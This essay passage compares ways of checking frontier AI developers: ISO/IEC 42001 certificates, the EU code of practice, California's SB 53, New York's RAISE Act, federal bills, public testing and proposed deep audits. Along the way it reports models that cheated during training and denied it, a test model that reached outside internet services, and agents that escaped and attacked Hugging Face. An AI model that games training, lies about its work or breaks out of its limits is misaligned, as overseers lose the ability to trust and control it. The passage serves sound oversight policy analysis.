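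A frontier developer may replace all its models in the year between two audits, whereas a factory will mostly have the same machines. Gray Swan has reports on five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A careful developer would repeat its risk assessment for each new model, but no outsider has to check that it has done so until the next audit.

The worst possible harms, such as an AI system helping someone to cause mass deaths, are rare or have never happened. Suppose six developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in any year, and certification would halve that risk. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 55% if none of them were certified and 74% if all were. A quiet decade is the likelier outcome in both cases, so it could not show whether the certificates had helped. (The percentages are invented and assume that the risks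 are independent.)

Researchers can study smaller failures instead, if these have the same causes as the large ones. Some evidence suggests they do. Faisal and InternetUA both report that, in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But the South African companies that reported far fewer disabling injuries than expected did not have a similarly large reduction in deaths, so a developer whose models seldom cheat may still be at risk of a different kind of catastrophe.

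Few auditors have the skills for this work. ISO published its standard on the competence of certification bodies in July 2025, after five of the six companies in the first table had obtained a certificate. Suppose a developer tells an auditor that it detects cheating by asking its models what they did and by reading their written reasoning. The AI Security Institute found that models often denied having cheated, and that reading their reasoning did not catch every case. An auditor who didn't know this might accept a control that misses much of what it is meant to detect.

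A developer can also change what it has promised. When Anthropic announced its certificate, it said the certification built on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's unilateral commitments to pause. It may have had good reasons, since a company that pauses alone can lose ground to less careful rivals.

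The change did not necessarily violate ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves most of an AI policy's content to the company. If senior managers approved the new version and staff updated the records, an auditor could have found everything in order. A customer who relied on the certificate as evidence of the old promise would then have had no way to tell from it that the promise had changed.

### What records are good for

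Supporters of process standards can answer that people must notice a failure before they can fix it. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, a configuration error left a task with no legitimate solution. The model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code that reached internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert. The incident caused no damage, and the institute strengthened its safeguards afterwards. The alert helped because someone had set it up in advance, which is the kind of preparation a management system is supposed to ensure.

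Clear responsibility is useful for a similar reason. If agents escape from a test at night, the engineer on duty needs to know whether she may shut the test down without asking anyone. The company can decide this in advance, and an auditor can check the answer by asking the engineer, so both can confirm that the arrangement exists before a catastrophe happens.

Outsiders depend on records as well. An evaluator needs a record of each version to check whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested, and an investigator needs logs of what the agents did to reconstruct an escape. Without these records, even an expert with full access could do little more than test the current model and guess about earlier versions and events.

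These benefits are real even if no one shows that certified companies have better models. But a company can keep good records without a certificate, and a certificate does not require it to publish them. The public first heard about the July escape from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. Several new laws therefore require developers to report serious incidents to a government.

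### Laws and proposals that go further

The table compares the main schemes by what outsiders check. Companies test their own models under most of these schemes, so the behaviour column covers only tests that outsiders run.

| Scheme | Documents | Practice | Model behaviour | Who pays for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | By sampling | Not required | The developer |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Yes | In part | Yes, with exceptions | The developer, or the EU when it investigates |
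| California's SB 53 | Yes | No routine check | No | No outside audit to pay for |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No routine check | No | No outside audit to pay for |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | In part | Yes | The US government |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | Yes | The British government |
| Gray Swan's tracker | No | No | Yes | Gray Swan |
| Proposed frontier AI audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably the developer |

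#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, separately from its quality management rules for high-risk systems. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to both.

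A company that follows the chapter writes a safety framework and tests its models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It sends the EU's AI Office a report before it puts a model on the market. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within longer periods for other harms.

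The chapter requires both the company and qualified independent evaluators to test the model. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it could also let a company avoid outside tests by not searching very hard.

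The chapter shares two weaknesses with ISO/IEC 42001. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and it chooses and pays its evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. However, the AI Office has powers that no certification body has comparable versions of. It can reject a poor justification, demand information and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

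#### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they take national and international standards into account. This requirement may be why xAI mentioned ISO/IEC 42001 in a framework dated the day before the law took effect.

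SB 53 covers two matters on which the published certificates are vague. The framework must address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A developer can still abandon a commitment, but if it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and protects employees who report serious risks. It doesn't require an outside audit, because legislators removed a provision that would have required one from 2030. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the main duties cover.

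New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under both laws, regulators mostly receive what the developer chooses to write, and learn about its actual practices when an employee speaks up or something goes wrong.

#### Federal bills and their evaluators

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the US Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems. A developer that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Because the government would run the programme, developers could not choose a lenient evaluator. But the department would have to compete with frontier developers for staff and update its tests as models improve.

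In October 2026, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

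A licence that an authority can withdraw gives an evaluator something to lose, and an entry test could keep out firms that know little about language models. But licensing could also shrink an already small pool of evaluators, or favour large audit firms that are better at completing applications than at testing models. Without licences, much would depend on who hires and pays the evaluators. If developers do, they could easily find a lenient one.

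#### Public tests and deeper audits

Public testing avoids part of this problem. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also keeps its test items private so developers can't train models on them. But Faisal notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Its independence is incomplete, but better protected than that of an auditor whose client pays for each report.

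Testers who work only from outside can't see how a developer trained a model, which warnings its staff ignored or what its unreleased models do. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that would cover these matters. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, check the developer's safety claims, and assess its models and practices. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

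Such an audit could answer questions that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves open. For example, auditors could check a sample of a developer's internal test runs for cheating and compare their count with the number of cases the developer's monitoring caught. If the monitoring caught 12 cases and the auditors found 60 in the same runs, the monitoring would have missed at least 80% of them, even if the developer had documented it well.

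Access and funding would both be hard to arrange. Developers would have to show outsiders valuable secrets, and they would probably pay for the audits, which would again give them a reason to choose a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors at random, as the Gujarat researchers did, is difficult when only a handful of organisations can do the work. Repeat checks may be more practical, and a government institute could carry them out at public expense.
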